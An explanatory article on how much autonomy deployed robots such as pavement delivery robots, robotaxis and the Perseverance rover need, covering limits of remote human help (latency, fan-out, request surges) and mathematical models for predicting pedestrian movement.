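# Robot autonomy among people: why deployed robots must run themselves and how they should model human behaviour

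## What autonomy means for a robot that works among people

Robot autonomy is a robot's ability to do its task in a given setting for some time without a person controlling it. How much autonomy a robot needs depends on where it works. A welding robot in a car factory needs little, because engineers have fenced off the space around it and scripted its movements. A robot that carries meals along a pavement or medicines along a hospital corridor works in a place that nobody has cleared for it, among people who never agreed to work with it. The person responsible for it may be in another city, so it has to keep itself running and anticipate what the people nearby will do.

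### One delivery and the loop behind it

Serve Robotics' *Form 10-K*, the US delivery company's annual report for 2025, describes a working day for one of its pavement robots. The robot starts at a depot. When it accepts an order, it drives to the restaurant, waits outside and messages the staff, who load the food. It then drives to the delivery address, where the customer meets it at the kerb and unlocks the lid. At night it returns to the depot to recharge.

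Between those stops the robot must do several things without a person controlling it. It must work out its position. GPS alone can be several metres out, enough to confuse the pavement with the road, so a rival company's robots combine it with camera images, as Starship Technologies' *Videos about Starship Robots* explains. The robot must also plan a path and keep clear of people. A Starship robot slows when something is beside it and stops when something is in front. To cross a road, it goes to a crossing point that the company has already mapped, checks for traffic and stays on the kerb if it cannot tell whether the road is clear. The robot must also detect its own faults. On a Serve robot, a mechanical brake stops the machine if the power or the computer fails. If the robot cannot get past an obstacle, it needs help from a remote supervisor. It must also keep enough charge to get home,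 or a member of staff has to fetch it.

Engineers usually describe this work as a loop of sensing, estimating, predicting, planning and acting. Suppose a woman steps out of a shop ahead of the robot.

- **Sensing:** cameras and ultrasonic sensors deliver raw images and distances.
- **Estimating:** software turns these into a description of the scene, with the robot here and a person three metres ahead, walking left.
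- **Predicting:** the software forecasts that in two seconds she will be in the robot's path.
- **Planning:** it compares slowing down, steering round her and stopping.
- **Acting:** the motors and brakes carry out the choice.

The loop then starts again with fresh data, many times a minute or many times a second, so that each pass can correct the errors of the last. Its parts run at different speeds. The European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), separate operational functions, such as braking for a sudden hazard, which take milliseconds, from tactical ones, such as choosing a lane or overtaking, which take seconds. A distant person can plausibly help with tactical functions, but helping with operational ones is much harder.

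### Autonomy, automation and self-governance

Automation is a narrower idea than autonomy. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz (2021), in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, illustrate it with a toaster that heats every kind of bread for the same time, whether or not the bread burns. A toaster that sensed how brown the bread was and stopped accordingly would have a little autonomy, because it would respond to the state of the world.

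Researchers in human-robot interaction mostly define autonomy by the absence of an operator. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers from four of the field's main publication venues. Of these, 238 used "autonomous" only as a label. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and 178 of those meant operational autonomy, the review's term for the degree to which a robot runs without a human operator's involvement.

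Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists use "autonomy" more broadly than roboticists do. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law". Kim and colleagues find two strands in the literature on human autonomy. Independence is freedom from outside control, and self-determination involves acting on goals that a person endorses and could revise. Roboticists adopted the idea of independence but little of self-determination.

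A teleoperated robot and a drone swarm under close human command both have low operational autonomy, but the robot would sit idle without its operator, while the drones pursue a goal through their own control software. A robot that wanders at random has high operational autonomy but accomplishes nothing in particular. Kim and colleagues also point to one study in which more autonomy raised people's trust in a robot and another in which it lowered it. They suggest that the first study varied the operator's involvement and the second varied the robot's apparent mental abilities. This is a plausible reading of the two papers, not the result of a new experiment.

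For deployment, the narrow meaning is the more useful. The operator's time costs money and the operator's absence creates the risk, whereas it makes no difference to a pedestrian whether the robot endorses its goals. The narrow meaning does leave out success, however, and Goodrich and colleagues offer a way to put it back. They take all the courses of events that a robot's program can produce within a time limit (its behaviour potential, BP) and the subset that reach the goal (its success potential, SP), and define

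fulfilment = |SP| / |BP|

where the bars stand for the size of each set. A value of one means that the robot always succeeds without help. A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool, with a strong enough air conditioner and enough time, has a fulfilment of one and almost no range of behaviour. This is how Goodrich and colleagues resolve the old puzzle of whether a thermostat counts as autonomous: it needs nobody, and it can do very little. A delivery robot has an enormous range of behaviour and a fulfilment below one.

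Fulfilment also depends on the setting. In one example from Goodrich and colleagues, a simulated robot has to cross a 17-by-17 grid with walls in the way. When its moves go as intended only 40 per cent of the time, the best policy the computer can find keeps it near the start, because the narrow gaps carry too high a risk of hitting a wall. When 90 per cent of moves go as intended, fulfilment is high, but the example does not isolate the effect of reliable movement, because they also lengthened the time limit and gave more weight to distant rewards. The measure counts every failure alike, which is a large gap for robots among people. A robot that fails by waiting at a kerb can have the same score as one that fails by hitting a cyclist.

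### The trouble with a single level

The best-known scale of autonomy comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from Level 0, with no driving automation, to Level 5. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4 the system must handle its own failures within the conditions its makers designed it for.

SAE wrote its automation levels for road vehicles, and delivery companies have borrowed them. Serve describes its pavement robots as Level 4. That fits on a clear stretch of pavement, where the robot drives with no supervisor overseeing its movement. At the next intersection on the same trip, a remote supervisor may help it across, and if its battery runs too low, someone has to help it in person. A single level covers all three situations, and it would describe Moxi no better. Moxi, the hospital robot that Serve acquired in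 January 2026, has to use lifts and pass through doors with badge readers.

Starship also claims Level 4, but its own pages describe the human role in two ways. One describes a remote assistant who constantly monitors the robots, while Starship Technologies' *7 million deliveries and counting* describes assistants on standby in case a robot needs them. Starship's Level 4 label is the same in both accounts, although these are different jobs with different staffing.

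The scale can reasonably be defended. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee responsible for it, said in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) that the levels are a comprehensive and coherent convention, though one that "could be other than it is". Their main use is to settle who must respond when something goes wrong, which lawyers and regulators need to know clearly. For judging how much help a robot needs, a list is more useful, covering the task, the place, the duration, and who acts when the robot cannot.

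### Teleoperation, remote assistance and supervision

In teleoperation, a distant person steers the robot directly. In remote assistance, a distant person answers the robot's question or suggests a course, while the robot keeps control of its motion. In supervision, a person watches one or more robots and steps in, by either method, when they see a need. The number of robots one supervisor can handle, called the "fan-out", depends on how often each robot needs attention.

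Wendling illustrates the first distinction with a driverless car that comes up behind a double-parked vehicle and can pass it only by crossing a double yellow line into the oncoming lane. The car signals the operations centre. If somebody there drives it round with a joystick, that is remote driving, and the car is Level 3 under the SAE standard. If that person sends instructions and the car makes the manoeuvre itself, that is remote assistance, and the car is Level 4.

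Companies and regulators differ on how much control remote staff should have over a vehicle. Waymo says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its robotaxi assistants respond to specific requests from the car, do not monitor it continuously, and give advice that the driving software can reject. However, a US-based team that handles crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Tesla allows more remote control. It told a US Senate inquiry that its remote staff can take over and drive at up to 10 miles per hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The European Commission's stricter 2022 rules allow a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is standing still, but not to drive.

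Some critics reject the distinction between remote driving and remote assistance. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, whatever the companies call them, and that what matters is whether the car and the assistant together are acceptably safe. He has a point when the advice decides the outcome. For example, Markey's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after relying on an assistant's incorrect information. But the engineering requirements still differ, because a person who is steering needs fresh video at every moment, while a person advising a stationary car can take a few seconds to answer.

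Markey's office asked seven companies how often their cars need remote help, and none would disclose it. Under the usual definition of autonomy, that figure is nearly a direct measure of it, so outsiders cannot tell how autonomous these cars are.

### Self-management and the minimal risk condition

Self-management means that a robot keeps itself working by monitoring its own energy, position and faults, recovering where it can, and stopping safely where it cannot. Goodrich and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that splits autonomy into self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, and self-sufficiency, "the capability of an entity to take care of itself". Self-management is the practical side of self-sufficiency. It gets less attention than navigation, but a robot that navigates perfectly still needs a person every day if it cannot get itself to a charger.

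A minimal risk condition is the safest state that a robot can reach when it cannot continue. The European Commission defines it for vehicles as a "stable and stopped state" that reduces the risk of a crash. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, lists typical reasons for needing one, including mechanical breakdown, failure of the driving system and leaving the conditions that the system was designed for. In January 2020 BSI wanted the likelihood of a collision "minimised", but by June it aimed to "reduce" the risk, which is more accurate because a stopped vehicle can still be in the way.

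Where the vehicle stops therefore matters a great deal. Draft United Nations guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, gives examples ranging from stopping in the lane to driving on to the nearest parking spot. The regulation it accompanies is still pending. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft regulation on 30 July, and it takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

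A car may also have to enter a minimal risk condition because remote help is unavailable. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time. This works only if the car can find a safe place and get there alone, even though it may already be in difficulty.

### Why a person is not just a moving obstacle

A robot that shares space with people also needs an agent model, which represents where another agent is, what it wants, what it has noticed and how it will act. The simplest version holds only a position and a speed. Starship says its robots work out whether an object is moving and how fast, then steer round it or stop until the way is clear. Serve's software also predicts the paths of other moving agents.

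A robot can predict where a rolling ball will go almost entirely from the ball's position and speed. A pedestrian differs in three ways that matter for planning. She has a goal, so she may turn towards a shop door, a turn the robot can't predict from her last two seconds of walking. She may or may not have noticed the robot, and the robot should infer different things from the same stride in each case. If she has noticed the robot, she may change course because of it.

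A robot can forecast a ball's path before planning its own, since nothing it does will affect the ball until they touch. But its forecast of a person depends on its plan, because she may react to what it does. If the robot slows, she may walk on in front of it; if it keeps going, she may wait. A robot that ignores this can stop for people who would have stepped aside, or count on people to step aside when they have not seen it.

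People's reactions depend on what they believe about the machine as well as on how it moves. Kim and colleagues report an experiment by Torre and others in which participants were less likely to swerve to avoid an autonomous robot than a teleoperated one. In a survey on marker lamps for automated vehicles, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, 72.3 per cent of pedestrians hesitated on seeing such a vehicle and 78.1 per cent of cyclists agreed that they would slow down. These answers are self-reported, and people may behave differently in the street. Still, both results suggest that an agent model fitted to how people move around each other, or around ordinary cars, may wrongly predict how they move around a robot.

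### Two questions and the evidence on them

How much a robot must do alone is connected to how it should reason about people, because a robot that misjudges people will stop more often and so need more help.

Formal arguments show what follows from assumptions about delay, attention and human choice, so their conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions. Tests on recorded crowds and in simulation make it easy to compare methods, but people in a recording cannot react to the robot being tested. Participants in live experiments can react, but these experiments are usually short and take place in controlled settings. Long field trials reveal problems that short studies miss, such as flat batteries, lost positions and blocked doorways. Fleet records cover far more distance than any trial, but the companies that keep them choose much of what to publish. Accident investigations reconstruct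 single failures in detail but do not establish how common they are. Observation and surveys of bystanders cover people who never chose to take part, including those who only stepped out of the robot's way.

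## The limits of remote human control, in theory

A company could avoid much of the difficulty of making a robot autonomous by paying people to drive it remotely. There are three reasons to think this fails at scale. Pictures and commands take time to travel, so a remote driver always reacts late to what happens around the robot. Each driver can attend to only a few robots. Many robots may also need help at the same moment.

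### Delay

While a signal travels, the robot keeps moving. The distance it covers is

distance = speed × delay

At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), a car moves 7.5 metres in the half second it takes for video to reach a remote driver and a command to return. This assumes a latency of 250 milliseconds each way, the median that Waymo gives for its assistants outside the United States. If the driver also needs one second to see the hazard and respond (an assumed figure), the car travels 22.5 metres in total before it begins to brake.

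The car covers two-thirds of that distance while the remote driver reacts, and a driver sitting in the car would need that time too. A steady half-second delay is therefore a weak argument against all remote driving, because a company can compensate by going slower. At 10 miles per hour, Tesla's limit for its remote staff, the car moves only 2.2 metres in half a second. A varying delay is a stronger argument. Half of all messages take longer than the median, and if the connection drops for two seconds, a car at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres with nobody in control. The car must therefore be able to brake by itself even when a person is steering. Senator Markey's office found that latency differed between robotaxi companies and inferred that each sets its own threshold for what is unsafe.

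A pavement robot travelling at 1.5 metres per second moves 0.75 metres in the same half second. It still needs to brake on its own when someone steps out right in front of it, but delay is otherwise little reason to make it autonomous.

Mars is on average 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a radio signal takes about 12.5 minutes each way. NASA's Perseverance rover covers about 93 metres an hour when it drives itself, so it would travel nearly 40 metres between sending a picture and receiving a reply. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) explains that this delay rules out "joy-sticking", or steering the rover directly from Earth. Staff at JPL, the laboratory that runs the mission, instead send a list of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, and the rover drives itself between them.

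Perseverance chose its own way round hazards for 75 per cent of the distance it had driven by December 2025 and followed a path sent from Earth for 23 per cent, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The figure usually given for its autonomous driving is over 90 per cent. collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) repeats it for the 45.22 kilometres covered by October 2026, against about 5 per cent for the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity. This figure overstates how much the rover steers itself, because it counts a drive as autonomous if the rover mapped the terrain as it went, even when it did not use the map to steer (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, 2025).

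The same team reports that this ability failed for two months in 2024, when the rover's software could find no safe path through rough ground. Planners on Earth sent it only as far as they could see in its pictures, and it averaged 43 metres per driving day, compared with 130 on its self-driven days. Some of that gap must come from the ground, which was the hardest the rover had encountered. For a comparison on the same ground, NASA estimates that Perseverance crossed a boulder field half a kilometre wide in about a third of the time that its other Mars rovers would have taken.

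Soviet drivers on Earth, however, steered the Lunokhod 2 rover on the Moon from television pictures, even though a signal takes about 1.3 seconds to get there. The rover covered 39 kilometres in less than five months of 1973, according to collectSPACE, while the Mars rover Perseverance took five and a half years to cover 45, with long stops to drill and take samples. A lag of a few seconds is tolerable when the machine is slow and nothing around it moves. On a street, a pedestrian walks more than three metres in the time a signal takes to reach the Moon and return.

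### Attention

Even if the connection had no delay, a company would have to pay remote operators, and the number it needs depends on how long each robot can work between interventions.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, assume that a robot becomes less effective the longer a person ignores it. Its neglect time, N, is how long it takes to fall below an acceptable minimum. Its interaction time, I, is how long a person then needs to put it right. Each robot therefore takes up a fixed share of one person's time:

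attention demand = I / (I + N)

The fan-out is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (I + N) / I = N / I + 1

A robot that runs for 20 minutes without help (its neglect time) and then needs one minute of help takes up one twenty-first of a person's time, so one person can look after 21 such robots (the fan-out). A car that a person drives remotely the whole time has a neglect time close to zero and a fan-out of one, so it saves no labour compared with an ordinary driver.

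The "+ 1" assumes that a robot keeps working while somebody helps it, as a car does when it moves while the driver steers. A delivery robot stuck behind a bin does no work while it is being helped, so only 20 of the 21 robots are working at any moment.

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in a 2004 follow-up, *Fan-out*, in which people raced for cash prizes to search simulated mazes. Each person had 18 robots to command. The simplest kind stopped at every obstacle, a second kind bounced off obstacles and kept trying, and a third could see a short distance and plan a way round.

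| Robot | Fan-out, dense maze | Fan-out, sparser maze |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans round obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

One person can clearly run more robots when the robots are more capable, at least in a maze. The experiment is weaker evidence for the formula. Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, since most of it is spent thinking, so they calculated it from the fan-out and checked that it stayed the same for all three robots. It did in these two mazes, but when a smaller display forced people to scroll, it was higher for the simplest robot than for the other two. The simulated robots also never crashed, so people had less reason to watch them than they would have on a street.

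Fan-out also depends on speed. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robot five times faster, its fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6 because it reached the next obstacle sooner. A company could therefore report a higher fan-out by slowing its robots down.

The formula also leaves out several costs, all of which reduce the number of robots that one person can really supervise:

- **Switching:** before helping a robot, a person has to notice that it needs help and work out what is going on around it. Olsen and Wood expect both to take longer as the number of robots grows. If they add one minute to the minute of help, the fan-out in the example drops from 21 to 11.
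- **Distrust:** people do not leave a robot alone for its full neglect time. Participants often redirected a robot early because they saw a dead end coming or doubted that it would cope.
- **Waiting:** the figure of 21 assumes that the robots take turns perfectly. If the times vary at random around the same averages (exponentially, in the standard queueing model), about 17 of the 21 are working at any moment, and a robot waits over three minutes for its one minute of help.

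The formula also counts a three-minute wait as the same loss everywhere, although waiting on a pedestrian crossing matters more than waiting beside a wall.

Remote driving can still save some labour when vehicles spend much of the day parked. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated remotely driven lorries whose operators switched vehicles between trips. At 0.6 operators per vehicle, or about 1.7 lorries per operator, the system was 40 per cent more efficient in labour cost, but with fewer operators, losses from delay rose steeply. That ratio may be worthwhile in freight but would hardly be economical for a robot that carries one meal at a time.

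### Requests that arrive together

Fan-out is an average, and a company that staffs for the average can be badly short of agents when demand rises. In an illustrative example, a company runs 1,000 vehicles and employs 70 remote agents, who take 30 seconds over each request. Each agent can answer 120 requests an hour, so together they can answer 8,400. On an ordinary day each vehicle sends one request an hour, so the agents have more than eight times the capacity they need.

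Then a power cut darkens the traffic lights, as one did in San Francisco in December 2025, and every vehicle starts sending 12 requests an hour. The fleet's total rises to 12,000 an hour, 3,600 more than the agents can handle. After one hour, a new request waits about 26 minutes. If the surge lasts one hour and the other 23 are normal, the day's average is still below 1,500 requests an hour, or about 17 per cent of capacity. A manager looking only at that average would conclude that the company had far too many agents.

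The backlog keeps growing only if vehicles go on sending requests while earlier ones are unanswered. If each vehicle instead stops and waits for its answer, the agents' 8,400 answers an hour are enough to keep 700 vehicles moving. The queue then settles with about 300 vehicles standing still, and a typical wait is under two minutes. This outcome is much milder for the agents, but its effect on everyone else depends on where the 300 vehicles have stopped. If they block the road, they may cause other vehicles to ask for help too. A vehicle that can reach a minimal risk condition without permission does far less harm while it waits.

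Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, modelled a car that foresees trouble and sends out a batch of simulated futures, with a different remote worker choosing a path for each one. They used 2018 test data from the robotaxi company Cruise, whose cars drove about 5,200 miles between disengagements, when a human had to step in. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 taxis, each driving 70,000 miles a year, would have about three disengagements every two hours. If each disengagement produced 500 one-minute tasks, the work would occupy only 13 people on average, but those 13 would need more than half an hour to clear a single batch.

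Even so, Daw and colleagues favoured remote help. They required that the centre exceed its capacity no more than one time in a thousand, and found that a fleet of 1,000 cars needed at most one worker per car even with these large batches, and far fewer with smaller ones. Surges therefore make remote help more expensive but do not rule it out. However, the staffing calculation treats each car as getting into trouble independently of the others, so it does not cover a power cut that affects the whole fleet.

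### The case for keeping people in control

David Mindell, a historian of technology and engineer at MIT, thinks that full autonomy is the wrong goal. In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he looks at deep-sea exploration, aviation, military drones and spaceflight. He argues that the most useful machines in these fields kept people closely involved, although many people had expected machines to progress from human control to full independence. Automation mainly changed where the people involved sat and when they made their decisions, in his view. An engineer who decides in advance how a vehicle will respond to an obstacle is still controlling it. On all six Apollo landings, a computer flew the lunar lander for most of the descent, and the commander took over part of the control near the surface to choose where to set down.

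Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects that engineers measure autonomy on scales where more automation always means less human control. The best-known research scale, by Thomas Sheridan, has ten levels, from a computer that offers no assistance to one that decides everything and ignores the human. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate quantities and argues that designers should usually aim for a high level of both. For example, a digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer frames the picture, sees a preview and can override the settings.

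Some roboticists agree with much of this. *Autonomy*, an online survey of human-robot interaction, describes autonomy as a means of supporting productive interaction, not an end in itself. It also suggests that robots that collaborate with people as peers may be harder to build than fully autonomous ones, because they must be able to act alone and recognise when they should not. Even Olsen and Goodrich, whose formula gives companies a reason to want autonomy, call robots that need no human intervention "an interesting but ultimately marginal goal".

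Perseverance fits Mindell's description well. Planners choose its general route and mark areas it must avoid, and the rover finds its own way between the rocks. Maimone and colleagues report that the robotic operations team has up to 60 engineers, who also handle the arm, the drilling and the maintenance. Unlike a space agency, a delivery company cannot afford that many people for each robot.

Mindell and Shneiderman have a good answer to the argument from attention. Fan-out depends on the ratio of neglect time to interaction time, so a better interface can help as much as a more independent robot. In the earlier example, cutting interaction time from one minute to 30 seconds raises fan-out from 21 to 41, as does doubling neglect time to 40 minutes. Their answer on delay is only partial, because a distant person can help with tactical choices but not with emergency braking.

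Consulting a person helps robots least when many of them ask at once, because nobody may be free to answer. One remedy is to let a supervisor answer once for the whole fleet, for example by telling every car to treat dark traffic lights as stop signs. However, a mistaken instruction would then also reach every car.

Autonomy also removes a human check, a loss that the arithmetic does not include. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, users frequently noticed that a robot was wandering into a dead end before the robot detected any problem. A person looking after 21 robots sees each one for about one minute in 21, and mostly sees those that have requested help. A robot that has misread its surroundings without detecting the error will not request it. Senator Markey's office argues on similar grounds that a fully driverless car needs far more rigorous remote-assistance safeguards than one with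 a human backup behind the wheel.

The check can also fail when the person gives wrong advice and the machine follows it. Every company that replied to the senator claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but his office thinks Waymo's school-bus case casts doubt on this.

A human check is easiest when the robot can safely wait for it. In December 2025, JPL let an AI model choose Perseverance's waypoints for two drives, of 210 and 246 metres. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and verified more than 500,000 variables while the real rover stayed parked on Mars. A car in moving traffic cannot wait, so people have to check its split-second decisions beforehand in testing or afterwards from its records.

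## Mathematical models of what a person will do next

A robot that makes its own split-second decisions among people needs an agent model to forecast where those people will be. Engineers have developed six main kinds, which differ in how much of a person's mental state they represent. The simplest treats a pedestrian as a moving object, while others include her destination, her willingness to step aside, or a false belief about which door is open. Each addition can explain behaviour that a simpler model gets wrong, but it also requires the robot to infer one more thing it cannot observe directly, using only a few seconds of walking.

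### Static and constant-velocity models

A static model predicts that a person will stay where she is. The robot plans around her current position and replans once she has moved. If she walks at 1.3 metres per second, the prediction is wrong by 2.6 metres after two seconds. Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha note in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* that such planners generally cannot find safe paths among fast-moving obstacles.

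A constant-velocity model adds her present speed and direction:

future position = current position + velocity × time ahead

This assumes that she will keep walking at her current speed and in her current direction. If she turns at a right angle into a shop, the forecast is off by 3.7 metres after two seconds, a larger error than if it had assumed she would stand still.

The model is also sensitive to measurement error. *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) took a pedestrian's movement over the last 0.4 seconds and repeated it 12 times to forecast 4.8 seconds ahead. If the camera's measurement of that movement is off by 10 centimetres, the predicted final position is off by 1.2 metres.

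Even so, the model matched or beat the neural networks of its day at predicting how people in recorded crowds would move. Pedestrians mostly walk straight, and their curves are hard to extrapolate. For example, one person in the recordings began turning left and then veered back to the right. Engineers still use the model. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) applies it to people walking straight and uses a similar formula, with constant turning speed, for people walking in circles.

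A more basic limitation is that the forecast stays the same whatever the robot does. RHINO and MINERVA, museum guide robots of the late 1990s, treated visitors as obstacles that did not react. They worked for weeks among crowds, but Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* that this assumption tends to produce behaviour that people find unpleasant. The robot's movement surprises someone, who reacts in a way the robot did not predict, and the two end up dodging back and forth.

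### The social force model

Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, gave each pedestrian a destination and a dislike of being crowded. They described her movement as if forces were acting on her, although the forces stand for her own motivation and nothing physically pushes her:

acceleration = (desired velocity − current velocity) / T + repulsion from people and walls + attractions + random fluctuation

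The first term, the goal term, pulls her back towards her preferred speed and direction over a time T, which Helbing and Molnár set at half a second. They drew preferred speeds from a bell curve with a mean of 1.34 metres per second, so a typical person starting from rest accelerates at about 2.7 metres per second squared.

The repulsion term grows steeply as someone gets closer. With their parameter values, a person standing still at a distance of d metres produces a push of

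7 × exp(−d / 0.3) metres per second squared

Another person's effect on a walker is 0.25 at one metre and 1.3 at half a metre. The field around a moving person is an ellipse stretched in the direction of travel, because others leave room for that person's next step. Anyone outside the walker's 200-degree field of view has half the usual effect.

These few rules reproduce some familiar crowd behaviour without any simulated person planning it. On a simulated walkway 10 metres wide, people heading the same way formed about four lanes. At a narrow door, one group went through until pressure from the other side stopped it, and then the flow reversed.

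The model assumes that walking is a nearly automatic reaction to a familiar situation. Helbing and Molnár restrict it to simple or standard situations and suggest decision theory for more complex choices, such as where to go. The model therefore needs the destination as an input. A robot watching a stranger has to guess the destination, and a wrong guess makes the goal term pull the predicted path in the wrong direction.

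The forces can also fail in a simple encounter. If a woman walks straight at a man who is standing still, his repulsion pushes her directly backwards. She doesn't start to go round him until a random fluctuation moves her sideways, whereas a real person would choose a side.

### Reciprocal velocity obstacles

A person approaching a robot usually expects to do some of the avoiding. Van den Berg and colleagues built this expectation into a geometric rule based on an older idea, the velocity obstacle, which is the set of velocities that would make a robot collide with another party if that party kept its present velocity. To avoid a passive obstacle, a robot only has to choose a velocity outside that set.

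Two parties who both follow this older rule swerve back and forth repeatedly. Suppose a robot and a man are heading straight for each other. Each swerves far enough to avoid the collision without the other's help. Their original courses are now clear, so both return to them, and the danger comes back.

The reciprocal rule halves each party's response. The robot's new velocity is the average of its current velocity and one that lies outside the velocity obstacle. In symbols, the forbidden set is

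RVO = { v′ : 2v′ − v is in the velocity obstacle }

where v is the robot's current velocity and v′ is the new one. If the pair need 0.4 metres per second of sideways speed between them to pass safely, each contributes 0.2.

Van den Berg and colleagues proved that the resulting motion is free of collisions and wobbles, provided that both parties follow the rule and pass on the same side. They will pick the same side if each chooses the permitted velocity closest to its current one. A robot heading for a goal, however, chooses the permitted velocity closest to the one that leads there. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *Independent Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots with Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles* that the two parties may then choose conflicting sides, producing a "reciprocal dance" like that of two people in a corridor. People usually sort this out, but robots following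 the rule cannot. To address this, Snape and colleagues enlarge the forbidden set on the side where the robot should not pass.

The rule also fails when the other person does not cooperate, for example because she is looking at her phone. The robot's first adjustment is then only half of what is needed, and each later pass of its control loop corrects roughly half of what remains. The robot may still avoid her if it has time, but it may hit her if she steps out at close range or if it turns slowly.

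Van den Berg and colleagues allow unequal shares of the responsibility for avoiding a collision, such as 80 and 20 per cent, as long as they total 100 per cent. The robot still has to know the person's share. *Improved Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Robots with ORCA-FLC* (2025) calls equal sharing unrealistic in practice and recalculates the share at each moment from the other party's speed, acceleration and distance. These measurements don't show whether the person has seen the robot, so they are only a rough guide to what she will do.

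### Goal inference under noisy rationality

The models above either ignore a person's destination or take it as given. Goal inference works it out from her movements. It relies on noisy rationality, the assumption that people usually, but not always, choose actions that serve their goals:

P(action | goal) = exp(βQ(action, goal)) / Σ exp(βQ(each available action, goal))

Q measures how well an action serves the goal. For a walker, *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) defines Q as minus the sum of the step's length and the distance still to go, so shorter routes score higher. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best one.

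The robot then applies Bayes' rule, which raises the probability of any goal that makes the observed action more likely:

P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a woman in a corridor is equally likely to be heading for exit A or exit B, and a step the wrong way carries a penalty of 1. With β = 2, she steps towards A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, if she is heading for A, and with probability 0.12 if she is heading for B. One step towards A therefore raises the probability that she is heading for A from 0.5 to 0.88.

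| β | P(A) after one step towards A | P(A) after two steps | Chance that the third step is towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.51 |

With β = 0.2, the robot would need to see 20 steps towards A to become as sure as it is after two steps with β = 2. After the same two steps, it could reasonably either drive behind her or wait, depending on β, which it cannot observe directly. Some robots estimate β as they watch a person move.

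For a longer forecast, the robot has to repeat the calculation for every step she might take. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, do this by simulating many copies of the person. The robot gives each copy a goal (in their grocery shop example, the position of an item on the shelves) and a value of β, both sampled from its current beliefs. It then moves each copy through a series of random steps, with better steps more likely. The copies' final positions form a probability map. A graphics processor moves all the copies at once and refreshes the forecast 125 times a second.

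*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several principled reasons for using the exponential formula. One is that, of all the distributions that match certain features of observed behaviour, it has the maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes the least beyond those features. The paper also notes that other models of noisy choice are plausible, and argues for richer ones.

To infer a person's goal correctly, the robot must have that goal on its list. If the woman in the corridor is walking to a drinks machine beside exit A, the robot will wrongly assign a 98 per cent probability to her leaving by that exit. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a person who steps round spilled coffee that the robot has not detected. The detour appears irrational under the robot's model, and if the robot stays confident in its forecast, it can come dangerously close to the person.

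The formula's output also depends on how engineers count the options. *LESS is More* (2020) describes a person choosing between one path to the left and one equally good path to the right, each with probability 0.5. If the engineer adds two more paths on the right, nearly identical to the first, the predicted probability of going left falls to 0.25, although nothing about the person has changed. The paper proposes giving similar paths less weight.

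### When the person changes her mind

Simple goal inference also assumes that the goal stays fixed. Suppose the woman takes five steps towards A, remembers that her car is parked near B, and turns back. With β = 2, each step back cancels one of the earlier steps, so the robot favours B only after the sixth. If the model allows a 5 per cent chance at every step that she has switched goals, two steps back raise the probability of B to 0.78. However, the robot can then mistake a brief detour for a change of goal.

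A change of goal is harder to detect in longer tasks, because some earlier actions still serve the new goal. Somebody who has chopped vegetables for a salad can use them in a stew. *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) describes a kitchen robot that tracks several subsets of a cook's past actions. After each new action, the robot checks whether any subset fits a known way of making one of its recipes. If none does, it infers that the cook has changed goals.

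The robot then looks for past actions that are still useful, discarding the most specialised ones first. It also chooses its own next action to learn more. It does jobs that many of the remaining recipes share, leaving the cook to do the distinctive ones, which reveal what she is making.

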